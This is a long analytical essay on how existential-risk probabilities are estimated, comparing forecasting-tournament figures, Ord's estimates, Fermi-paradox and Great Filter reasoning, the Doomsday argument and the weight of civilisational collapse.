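In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collected estimates from a larger group in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Of the 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions that are settled within a year or two. The other 80 were experts on particular hazards or on existential risk in general.

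*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's results as its "gold standard" for biological catastrophes and describes how the tournament worked. Participants first answered 59 questions alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their answers in separate groups, before the organisers merged the groups and let the two sides argue.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored better the closer their predictions were. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

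The table compares the median forecasts with Ord's figures. Most of the numbers come from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. The expert column shows the answers of specialists in each hazard, except in the last row, which covers experts of every kind.

| Hazard | Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Experts, extinction by 2100 |
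|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Natural disease | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – |
| All causes | 16.7% | 1% | 6% |

"Extinction" here means a world population below 5,000. Ord's column covers a longer period and a wider range of outcomes, so his figures should be somewhat higher. The totals come from a separate question and don't equal the sum of the rows.

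In every column, the estimated risk from human-made hazards is far higher than the risk from natural ones, but the estimates differ enormously. Biology experts thought an engineered pathogen was 100 times as likely to cause extinction as the superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

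### The gap widens with the size of the disaster

Natural hazards look much more important in estimates of smaller catastrophes. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that various causes would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. It gave war 23% and natural pandemics 22%.

The tournament also asked about disasters that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For these, the superforecasters' figures for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to 6.9% by 2100, and their figures for natural hazards to about 1.05%. The human-made total is nearly seven times as large. For extinction, the same sums give 0.46% and 0.006%, a ratio of about 76. (Adding medians is rough, but good enough for comparisons of this size.)

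The change is clearest for disease. The superforecasters thought natural pathogens were slightly more likely than engineered ones to kill a tenth of humanity (1% versus 0.8%), but they thought engineered pathogens were more than five times as likely as natural ones to kill everyone.

Forecasters can use past epidemics to estimate the risk of large natural ones. Williams, who wrote up the biological results with the institute, reports that many teams started from epidemics that killed at least 1% of the world's population. They most often estimated that these occur at a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, which would mean a 20% to 24% chance of another by 2100. Most then lowered the figure because of vaccines, antibiotics and better health. For engineered pathogens, most teams found no past attack large enough to count.

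### What kind of evidence a judgement is

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 published probabilities for 13 kinds of hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without a specific model or data set behind it.

They rated each method on its rigour, how it handles uncertainty, how easily small research groups can use it, and how useful its results are. Individual opinion, the category in which they place Bostrom's 2002 figure, scored well only for ease of use. Surveys that average many opinions did better on rigour, and structured methods, in which experts explain their answers, hear objections and then revise, did better still. The tournament, held two years later, was largely an experiment with this kind of structured method.

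A formal model doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes and spreads. The estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million because the researchers disagreed about what to put into the model.

For such reasons, RAND avoided ranking hazards by probability when the US government asked it to assess six of them. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the published research for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which a 2022 law had told to examine threats to civilisation over the next 30 years. They argue that a single scale of probability would hide more than it revealed, since knowledge of an asteroid's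 orbit and opinions about AI are such different kinds of evidence. They compared the hazards like this instead:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Risk over the next decade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | One about 3 km across every 10 million years | Constant or falling | Craters and telescope surveys |
| Supervolcanoes | One eruption every 15,000 years | Constant | Clear that they happen, limited on global effects |
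| Pandemics | No single figure | Rising | Strong for natural disease, little for engineered |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Rising | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Rising | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Rising, by an unknown amount | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

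Willis and colleagues think the evidence is good enough to call a catastrophe very unlikely for only two of the six hazards, asteroids and supervolcanoes. These are also the only two whose risk they don't expect to rise. This supports Bostrom's view of where the danger is growing, but not Ord's ratio of 1,700 to one or any other. The assessment is a review of existing research, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence for that research's conclusions.

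### Why the natural estimates add little to the fossils

Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 per century matches the rate of one in a million per year that fossil lifespans suggest. The superforecasters' two estimates for natural risks add up to 0.006% over 78 years, or about one in 1.3 million per year. Such close agreement would be impressive if the three sources were independent.

The bound from human survival, Ord's estimate and the forecasters' estimate are not independent. Ord helped derive the bound, and the forecasters could read both that work and his book. An error in the fossil evidence would probably make all three figures wrong.

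Ord's estimates for individual hazards add some information. He gave supervolcanoes one in 10,000 and asteroids one in a million, so almost all of his total for natural risk comes from eruptions. If a magnitude 8 eruption happens every 17,000 years, the chance of one in any century is 0.6%. Ord's figure then implies that about one in 60 such eruptions would cause an existential catastrophe. Given that the genus *Homo* has survived, at most about one in 50 would cause extinction, so his figure is near the top of the range. That might be justified because he also counted collapses from which people never recover. But later evidence that Toba barely cooled eastern Africa suggests that one in 60 is too high.

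Any new information experts provide must therefore be mostly in their estimates for human-made hazards, which is also where they disagree most.

### Who becomes an expert on extinction

The organisers recruited experts partly through groups that work on existential risk, and people who think a danger is absurd rarely spend a career on it. Williams warns that the biologists don't represent their field. Fourteen biology experts took the first survey, but only seven took the last one, which supplied the figures in the table. The original group included eight graduate students and one professor.

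Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reported that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a leading cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also reported that about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

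Temperament may also explain some of the spread in the estimates. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war too. Knowledge of computing shouldn't make anyone more afraid of a virus, but a general sense that the world is fragile could raise all three estimates.

The two sides agreed much more about some smaller or nearer events. Williams reports fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and biological weapons attacks, even though the experts' extinction figure was 100 times higher. The people most and least worried about AI also largely agreed on 45 shorter-term questions. But superforecasters and experts also disagreed about catastrophes less severe than extinction. Superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI experts gave 12%.

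Selection can also push estimates down. Beard and colleagues describe David Manheim's interviews with infectious disease specialists, many of whom at first refused to accept that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. When Manheim asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, all but one gave up that position. They still didn't want him to quote them, because they feared for their reputations.

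High estimates of AI risk also come from people who don't study extinction. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or an equally bad outcome. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but the sample is far broader than the tournament's 30 or so AI specialists. However, the respondents' expertise in building AI doesn't make them good at forecasting its effects on the world.

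### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasters can't build a track record on extinction as they can on daily rain. Even humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for the superforecasters' estimate over the experts'. The superforecasters gave survival a 99% chance and the experts gave it 94%, so the outcome would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.05 to one.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, was meant to fill this gap. The superforecasters who scored best put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.088%, about a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The best-scoring experts put it at 0.24%, against 3% for all the AI experts. But these top groups had only 16 and five people. Superforecasters also did well mainly by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, whom they often know. The method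 rewards knowing what people think, and most people may be wrong about a new danger.

Some of the short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute followed up on 38 forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* and found that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated how fast cheap hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air would advance.

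Across all 38 forecasts, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. How well people predicted the next three years also had no clear connection with how worried they were about extinction by 2100.

The surprise about AI still matters, because participants' estimates of the risk depended on how fast AI progressed. In the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. In the survey, they put it at 1% if AI able to replace human workers arrived by 2070. For the AI experts who answered, the figure rose from 2% to 6%. Participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The higher figures are more relevant to someone who accepts the participants' reasoning but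 now expects such AI by 2070.

### Thorstad's case that the figures are inflated

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that writers on existential risk publish probabilities far higher than their arguments support. In his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he examines the best-known figures and asks what evidence would lead a neutral reader to them. He also disputes the idea that existential risk will soon fall to a very low level.

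Thorstad's clearest case against Ord's estimates is climate change. Ord gives it one chance in 1,000 of causing an existential catastrophe, but in his own chapter on it he finds no convincing way for warming to do so. Thorstad also objects that past epidemics, laboratory leaks and weapons programmes all fell very far short of extinction, so listing them doesn't justify Ord's estimate of one in 30 for engineered pandemics.

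Thorstad also criticises an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who put the risk from power-seeking AI at 5% by 2070. Carlsmith split the problem into steps, giving a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI becomes possible, 80% that there are strong incentives to build it, 40% that safe versions are much harder to build, and 65% that some systems then seek power in very damaging ways. These multiply to about 14%, and two further steps bring the total down to 5%. Laying out the steps lets critics see where they disagree, but each number is still a judgement. Thorstad thinks the argument is weakest on its most important point, which is why such systems would seek power over people at all.

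Ord says he aims to get the order of magnitude right, which is a partial reply because it concedes that his figures are rough. It doesn't help much with pathogens, where the superforecasters' estimate is 330 times lower than his. Another reply is that biologists keep the most worrying details secret to avoid helping attackers. The tournament's organisers had the same fear, so they asked about extinction from pathogens only in surveys, without discussion. The secrecy may well be wise, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the hidden evidence justifies a high figure.

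A defender could also say, as Bostrom did about the cave and the lion, that a danger can be real before anyone can describe how it would kill. That is a fair reason not to put the risk at zero, but it gives no reason to choose one in 30 over one in 3,000.

The tournament results support Thorstad on some hazards but not others. The superforecasters nearly agreed with Ord on nuclear war. Their estimate for AI was 26 times lower than his, but they still ranked it as the most likely cause of extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the hazards, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

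### How far the human-made estimates would have to fall

If Thorstad is right, the published figures are much too high. The table shows how many times smaller each total for human-made risk would have to be to equal the risk from nature. The third column uses the best guess for natural risk, one in a million a year, and the last column uses the survival bound of one in 87,000 a year. Both columns adjust the natural risk to the period each forecast covers.

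| Estimate | Human-made risk | Fall needed to match the best guess | Fall needed to match the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 16.7% | 1,700 times | 150 times |
| Tournament experts | 4.6% | 580 times | 50 times |
| Superforecasters | 0.46% | 60 times | 5 times |
| Superforecasters, without AI | 0.084% | 11 times | Already slightly below it |

The third column is fairer because it compares one best guess with another. By that measure, even the superforecasters' estimate of human-made risk would have to be 60 times too high for natural risk to be greater.

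Errors of that size are possible. For the same project, the institute asked members of the public about extinction, and their answers were about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "one in a million", instead of percentages. One of the institute's staff expected a much weaker effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had settled views, but the tournament didn't test this. If the effect did apply to them, it would also lower their estimates of natural risk. The fossil record would show that those estimates had become too low, but there is no such record for correcting their estimates of human-made risk.

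The superforecasters' nuclear figure looks doubtful. They put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity at 4%, and of one leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive at 0.074%. So they thought about one in 54 of these catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, although there is still food for more than a billion people in the worst famine simulation. If the true share were one in 1,000, the nuclear risk would be 0.004%, about half the best guess for natural hazards over the same period. Human-made hazards would then be the greater extinction risk only because of AI and engineered pathogens, for which RAND found very little evidence.

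## Indirect arguments from the absence of aliens and from our place in history

Direct evidence is scarce, so a general argument about how civilisations end would be very useful if it worked. In 2002 Bostrom described three such arguments. One starts from the absence of visible aliens, another from our place among all the people who will ever live, and the last from the chance that we live in a computer simulation. They support the claim that technology is the main danger only if they give us reason to think that self-destruction is more likely, not just that civilisation will end early.

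### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, begins by observing that everything we see in space looks natural. He expects some of our descendants to settle other stars within a million years if they can, and to change what they settle in ways visible from far away. A few willing colonists would be enough. A million years is short compared with the age of the galaxy, so if civilisations like ours were common, others should have done this already. Yet none of the billion trillion or so stars whose past we can see appears to have produced a civilisation that did. People call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was.

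Something must make it extremely hard to get from dead matter to a visible interstellar civilisation. Hanson calls this the Great Filter and lists nine steps where it could lie: a suitable star system, a molecule that copies itself, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and expansion into space. If our ancestors already took the improbable step, we are rare and lucky. But if it is still to come, nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage gets no further, and we should expect to fail too.

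The filter could also be spread over several steps. One of Hanson's illustrations has eleven, with a 1% chance of passing each. The chance of passing them all is one in 10²², low enough to leave a billion trillion (10²¹) stars empty. One of the eleven is humanity's own survival, so we would have only a 1% chance even with most of the filter behind us. But the steps need not be equally hard, and Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in the biology of the distant past.

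A filter ahead of us would have to stop almost every civilisation. If a million civilisations had reached our stage and 99% had destroyed themselves, 10,000 would still have been free to expand. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) make this objection to all such explanations in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, since nobody knows why war or careless engineering would destroy civilisations so reliably. Natural hazards are an even worse candidate, because at the risk of one in a million a year that fossils suggest, more than a third of civilisations would survive the million years that Hanson allows. So if a late filter destroys civilisations, they probably cause it themselves, and this part of the argument does bear on Bostrom's claim.

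However, the Great Filter need not involve extinction. Travel between stars may be too hard even for very advanced machines, and Hanson notes that we would then have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system.

### Why life on Mars would be bad news

The easier the past steps were, the more of the filter must lie ahead. Suppose you give it a 25% chance each of lying at the origin of life, at the origin of complex cells, at the evolution of intelligence or in our future. Finding simple life on Mars that had arisen independently would rule out the first option and raise the chance that the filter lies ahead to 33%. Finding fossils of many-celled animals there would also rule out the second and raise the chance to 50%. This is why Bostrom wrote that finding independent life would be bad news, and that a relatively advanced form would be "especially depressing".

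The life would have to have started independently of life on Earth. Meteorites have carried rock between Mars and Earth, and if they carried microbes too, life may have started only once. Hanson adds that life that came from outside the solar system would even be mildly reassuring, because it would have had perhaps ten billion years to get through the hard early steps.

In September 2025 NASA announced that its Perseverance rover had found a possible sign of ancient life on Mars. The rock contains organic carbon and small spots rich in iron minerals that microbes often produce on Earth. Chemistry without life can produce them too, and scientists would probably need to study the sample in a laboratory on Earth to tell which process made them. *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (Rahvar and Rouhani, 2026) also cites a 2025 report of possible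 signs of life in the air of K2-18b, a planet orbiting another star. Other teams that analysed the telescope data found the signal too weak to be convincing.

Confirmed life around another star would be a clearer warning than life on Mars, because it would almost certainly have arisen independently of life on Earth. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, estimates that objects from other stars hit Earth about once every 200 million years. Life appeared so early in Earth's history that it could have arrived this way only if nearly all such objects carried it.

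Life's early appearance on Earth is some evidence that life starts easily, but a selection effect weakens it. If intelligence usually takes about four billion years to follow, only planets where life began early will have observers. *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011) concludes that the early start is consistent with life being arbitrarily rare, and that finding a single case of life that arose independently of ours would be much stronger evidence that life starts easily.

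Kipping allows for the selection effect and compares the hypothesis that life starts quickly on planets like Earth with the hypothesis that it starts slowly. If a planet is habitable for a total time *T* and life appears after a time *t*, then for dates like Earth's the odds in favour of a quick start are at least

*T* / (2*t*)

Earth will probably be habitable for about 5.3 billion years in all. The oldest clear fossils date from about 700 million years after the oceans formed, which gives odds of nearly 4 to 1 in favor of life starting quickly. A recent genetic estimate puts the common ancestor of all living things only about 200 million years after the oceans formed, which raises the odds to 13 to 1. Kipping warns that this date may prove wrong and that planets like Earth may be rare. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) also finds strong evidence for a quick start, but for a different reason.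 It argues that the selection effect does not apply, because Earth was a typical planet of its kind before life began.

### How surprising the silence is

Rahvar and Rouhani turn the absence of aliens into a limit on how long civilisations last. They assume that the galaxy has about a million habitable planets, each of which can support life for about five billion years. If a fraction *f* of these planets produce a technological civilisation that lasts *L* years, the number that exist at any one time is

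*N* = 1,000,000 × *f* × *L* / 5,000,000,000

If every planet produces a civilisation, *N* reaches 1 when *L* is 5,000 years. They conclude that, on these assumptions, civilisations typically last no more than 5,000 years. An average lifespan that short would mean a risk of at least 2% a century.

The limit depends on the assumption that every habitable planet produces a civilisation. If only one in a thousand does, the limit becomes five million years. Rahvar and Rouhani also grant that civilisations could last up to about 100,000 years and still miss one another, so the silence doesn't really support the lower figure. They also write, mistakenly, that we should now be receiving radio signals from any civilisation that broadcast anywhere in the galaxy in the past 100,000 years. Signals arriving today from a planet 10,000 light years away left it 10,000 years ago. If a civilisation there stopped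 broadcasting before then, its last signals passed Earth before anyone was listening.

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model this timing. People have been able to listen for about 65 years, so we could have heard a broadcast from a given planet only if it was sent during a particular 65-year window in that planet's past. They also assume that signals fade out beyond a certain distance, and regard a few hundred light years as a generous limit. Across a wide range of assumptions, the median chance that we would have heard from anyone by now is under 42%. It is under 6% if other planets take as long as Earth did to produce a civilisation. We should therefore expect radio silence even if civilisations are fairly common. But this doesn't answer Hanson's argument, because a civilisation that rebuilt whole star systems would be visible from much further away and for much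 longer.

Sandberg and colleagues have a more general answer. The usual way to estimate the number of civilisations is to multiply a best guess for each of several factors, such as the share of planets that produce life. They use an invented example to show how this can mislead. It has nine factors, each anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation at each star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than one in 10⁴³. Using the whole range for every factor instead of its midpoint raises that chance to 21%, because several factors can easily be low together, which makes their product tiny.

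The real factors are much more uncertain than that. The most uncertain is the rate at which life begins, and Sandberg and colleagues think estimates of it could be wrong by a factor of 10⁵⁰ or more. The table shows their results.

| Chance that we are alone | Before looking for aliens | After finding none |
|---|---|---|
| In our galaxy | 52% | 53% to 99.6% |
| In the observable universe | 38% | 39% to 85% |

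The range in the last column comes from different kinds of evidence. Listening to nearby stars changes the figures by a few percentage points, while the absence of any settlement in our galaxy changes them a great deal.

The failure to detect aliens lowers the estimate of the most uncertain factor the most. It lowers the median estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers the median estimate of how long civilisations last by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues therefore call it "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct.

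This depends heavily on how little we know about the origin of life, and Kipping's result, seven years later, reduces that ignorance. Their model gives a 50% probability that life starts less than once per habitable planet on average. Before accounting for the search for aliens, it also gives a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. By a rough calculation, odds of 13 to 1 against a slow start to life would cut that chance to about 5%. Something else would then have to explain why we have found no aliens, and the obvious candidates are the steps between the first cells and humans.

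### Whether intelligence needed several lucky steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. The pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so it would be an odd coincidence if intelligence usually took about as long to evolve as stars last. If it usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared sooner. But if it usually takes far longer, the few planets that produce it will tend to do so late. Carter concluded that our evolution depended on at least one "hard step", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as a step that is unlikely to happen in the time available.

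Hanson argues that hard steps should be roughly evenly spaced in the fossil record, however hard each one is. For example, a burglar with an hour to open five locks by trial and error would almost always fail if the three hardest normally took 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases of success, those three locks would take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, because much slower attempts would run out of time.

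The most popular candidates fit this pattern. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists them as the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 840 million years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Each also seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

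But Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps. A step can seem to have happened only once because other lineages that took it died out without leaving a trace, or because the first to succeed took all the space and resources. Biologists long thought that complex cells had captured photosynthetic bacteria and turned them into working parts only once, over a billion years ago, but then recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died in the distant past, nobody would know about them. On this view, humans came late because the planet had to change first, for instance by building up enough oxygen for large animals.

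Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, disagree. They think the genetic code and symbolic language were especially hard steps. A code is useless until something can read it. In cells, the machinery that reads the genetic code is built from instructions written in that code, so the two had to develop together. They see a similar problem in language. Both steps are behind us, which would be good news, but they offer this as a conjecture and don't estimate how rarely life gets through them.

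If Mills and colleagues are right and life also starts easily, more of the filter must lie in the rarity of suitable planets or in our future. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion would change if the uncertainty about the past steps fell below seven powers of ten, but it is still far larger than that. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard steps but don't claim to have refuted them, and neither side can put a probability on any of them. For now, the absence of aliens should raise our estimate of the risk of self-destruction only slightly.

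### Horseshoe crabs and the dangers of intelligence

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) suggests that intelligence itself may be the filter. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without endangering themselves. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent farming and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. Klotz argues that any ability general enough to cure diseases can also create them, so intelligence may tend to destroy the species that has it. He applies this argument mainly to artificial general intelligence (AI as flexible as a human mind), which he thinks would have the same problem even if its goals matched ours.

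The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because they are a group of related species and we are a single one. Our line of descent is as old as theirs. Even at the highest extinction rate estimated from fossils, a typical mammal species lasts about 560,000 years, so it is not unusual that ours has survived for 300,000. Klotz also chose some of the most durable lineages on Earth, which he admits creates a survivorship bias. More than 99% of species that ever lived are extinct, and hardly any of them were intelligent.

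He also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young. This is a real disadvantage of intelligence, but it has nothing to do with self-destruction, and humanity, with eight billion people, has plainly overcome it.

The claim that intelligence predictably leads to self-destruction is based on one case, humans, who have not destroyed themselves. Neanderthals were also intelligent, and they died out without inventing anything that could have killed everyone. The argument's remaining support is that people have built nuclear weapons and may build worse, which we already knew from studying the weapons. Klotz cites the absence of any sign of aliens as further support but calls this speculative, and if Sandberg and colleagues are right, it adds very little. He also concedes that the 300,000 years our species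 has existed are too short a time to judge intelligence.

### The Doomsday argument

Carter also thought of an argument that doesn't depend on the absence of aliens. The philosopher John Leslie developed it, and the astrophysicist Richard Gott published his own version in 1993. The argument treats you as a random sample from all the humans who will ever live.

Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose humanity either ends fairly soon, after 200 billion births in all, or lasts a long time and reaches 200 trillion. Suppose also that you give the early end a probability of 1%.

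Now consider your place in the order of births, which is somewhere near number 100 billion. If you are equally likely to be anyone, the chance of having exactly your number is one in 200 billion if humanity ends early and one in 200 trillion if it lasts. Your number is therefore 1,000 times as likely if humanity ends early. Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds by this ratio:

(1 / 99) × 1,000 ≈ 10 to 1

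The chance of an early end has risen from 1% to 91%, although you have learned nothing about any danger.

Gott's version does not require choosing two totals. A random person has a 95% chance of being in the middle 95% of all humans by order of birth. If we are in that group, the number of people still to be born is between 1/39 of the number born so far and 39 times that number. With 100 billion past births and about 130 million new ones a year, humanity would last between 20 and 30,000 more years at the present birth rate. This range is wide enough to be compatible with almost every forecast of the risk this century.

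### Replies to the Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument treats you as a random sample from a group that philosophers call the reference class, but nobody has settled who belongs in it. If it includes Neanderthals, we are later in the order of births than we thought. If it includes only people who have heard of the argument, it began in the 1980s and might end simply because people lost interest. Bostrom thought the argument might be sound in theory but that our situation doesn't meet some of its conditions.

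Brewer and colleagues think this problem is less serious than it looks. In their example, Alice knows only that she was born in Wales and wonders how its population compares with that of the United States. Her birth is evidence that the Welsh are a large share of the two populations combined, and it raises the chance that Wales is the more populous country from 1/2 to 3/4. If she instead compares the United Kingdom with North America, she learns about different shares, but the two calculations don't conflict. This makes the choice of group less arbitrary, but it doesn't get rid of the Doomsday argument. By the same formula, being among the first 100 billion people is evidence that they are a large share of everyone who will ever live. Since we know roughly how many people have lived so far, a larger share means that fewer people will ever live in total.

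The self-indication assumption does get rid of it. This is the principle that your existence is evidence for whatever makes your existence more likely. A future with 200 trillion people has 1,000 times as many chances to include you as one with 200 billion, so the odds of an early end fall by a factor of 1,000 before you consider your place in the order. Your place then raises the odds by the same factor, which returns the chance of an early end to 1%.

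The assumption has a strange consequence, which philosophers call the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. If two theories of the universe were otherwise equally good and one predicted a trillion times as many observers, a philosopher who accepted the assumption would be practically certain of that one without doing any experiment. The assumption also makes the Great Filter more worrying. Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, pointed out in 2010 that it favours theories in which many planets reach our stage. If many do and we still see no aliens, the filter must come after our stage. Anyone who uses the assumption to answer the Doomsday argument therefore has another reason for pessimism.

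Thomas defended the survival record by matching beliefs to known chances, and an earlier paper, *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021), applies the same idea to this argument. If a fair coin toss next year were to decide whether humanity ends early (heads) or lasts (tails), a believer in the Doomsday argument would have to be about 99.9% sure of heads, because our early place in the order is 1,000 times as likely if humanity ends early. This is hard to accept when everyone knows that the coin is fair. Thomas argues that we should still give heads a 50% chance, even though we know our place in the order. The same goes for an asteroid or a war, where we should rely on our best estimate of its chance.

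This seems the best of the replies. It doesn't require choosing a reference class, and it is consistent with the interpretation of human survival that leaves the bound on natural risk unchanged.

### An early end from any cause

Even if the Doomsday argument were sound, it would not change how likely natural causes of an early human extinction are relative to human-made ones. Suppose that before using the argument, you put the chance of early extinction at 0.01% from natural causes and 1% from human-made causes. Your place in the order of births is equally likely in both cases, so both chances grow by the same factor.

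| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Early end from natural causes | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| Early end from human-made causes | 1% | 90% |
| Humanity lasts | 98.99% | 9% |

The calculation leaves human-made hazards 100 times as likely as natural ones to end humanity early, just as they were before it. Someone who started out thinking the two were equally dangerous would still think so afterwards. The argument can therefore make the total risk look much worse, but it can't support Bostrom's claim that most of that risk comes from technology.

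The end might not be a catastrophe either. The calculation is about the number of births, so if the birth rate fell to ten million a year, another 100 billion births would take 10,000 years. And if our descendants changed so much that they left the reference class, humanity in that sense would end without anyone dying.

The simulation argument also leaves open whether the danger is natural or human-made. Bostrom argues that a technologically mature civilisation could run huge numbers of simulations of people like its ancestors. If one civilisation in a thousand reached that stage and each ran a million simulated histories, there would be about a thousand simulated histories for every real one, and we would probably be in one of them. The conclusion fails only if almost no civilisations reach that stage or almost none of those that do run many such simulations. Only the first alternative is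 bad news about survival, and it would be true whether civilisations destroyed themselves, died of natural causes or stopped advancing. If we are in a simulation, the danger that someone will switch it off is neither natural nor of our own making.

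## How civilisation changes the danger from natural hazards

For most of the 200,000 years in which *Homo sapiens* has survived natural hazards, people hunted and gathered in small groups, without power grids, container ports or nuclear weapons. Baum thinks their survival is weak evidence about modern society and concludes that natural risks may be much larger than the survival bound suggests.

He accepts that the record rules out frequent hazards that nobody could survive. But the only known hazard he considers unsurvivable is a nearby stellar explosion, which has an estimated chance of about three in a billion a year. For all other hazards, the death toll depends on what people eat, how they travel and which machines they rely on.

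Baum also objects to counting only extinction. He defines collapse as an event in which a population loses much of its culture and technology, whether or not it shrinks. Foragers had no civilisation to lose, so they could have lived through many asteroid impacts or eruptions that would ruin ours.

### How much a collapse matters

To compare the two outcomes, Baum gives a collapse a weight, *w*:

*w* = expected loss from a collapse / expected loss from extinction

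*w* is close to zero if survivors would soon rebuild everything, and close to one if they never would. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, *w* is roughly the chance that a collapse is permanent. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might instead set *w* at about 0.5 for a disaster that killed half of humanity, however quickly the rest recovered.

Which of two risks is more serious can depend on how likely a collapse is to be permanent. Suppose one hazard has a 1% chance per century of causing a collapse but can't kill everyone, and another has a 0.1% chance per century of causing extinction. If one collapse in a hundred is permanent, the second hazard is ten times as serious as the first, but if half are permanent, the first is five times as serious as the second.

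Researchers disagree about which is closer to the truth. Bostrom and Ord think that survivors would very probably recover, while Baum and several colleagues were less hopeful in 2019. Optimists can point out that people invented farming independently in several parts of the world, and that survivors of a modern collapse would start with books, tools and domesticated crops. However, earlier generations have already dug up the coal and oil that were easiest to reach. No global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed, so nobody has data on recovery, and Baum advises against assuming that *w* is near zero or one.

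The superforecasters' estimates for extinction by 2100, and for disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, give a rough idea of what is at stake. The table shows the risk of extinction plus *w* times the risk of collapse, assuming that every such disaster causes a collapse.

| Weight of a collapse | Natural hazards | Human-made hazards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006% | 0.46% | 76 |
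| 0.01 | 0.016% | 0.52% | 32 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.53% | 3.7% | 7 |
| 1 | 1.05% | 6.9% | 6.6 |

Natural hazards look up to 175 times as serious when collapse is counted as well as extinction, so Baum is right that counting it matters a great deal. But human-made hazards are still more serious in every row of the table.

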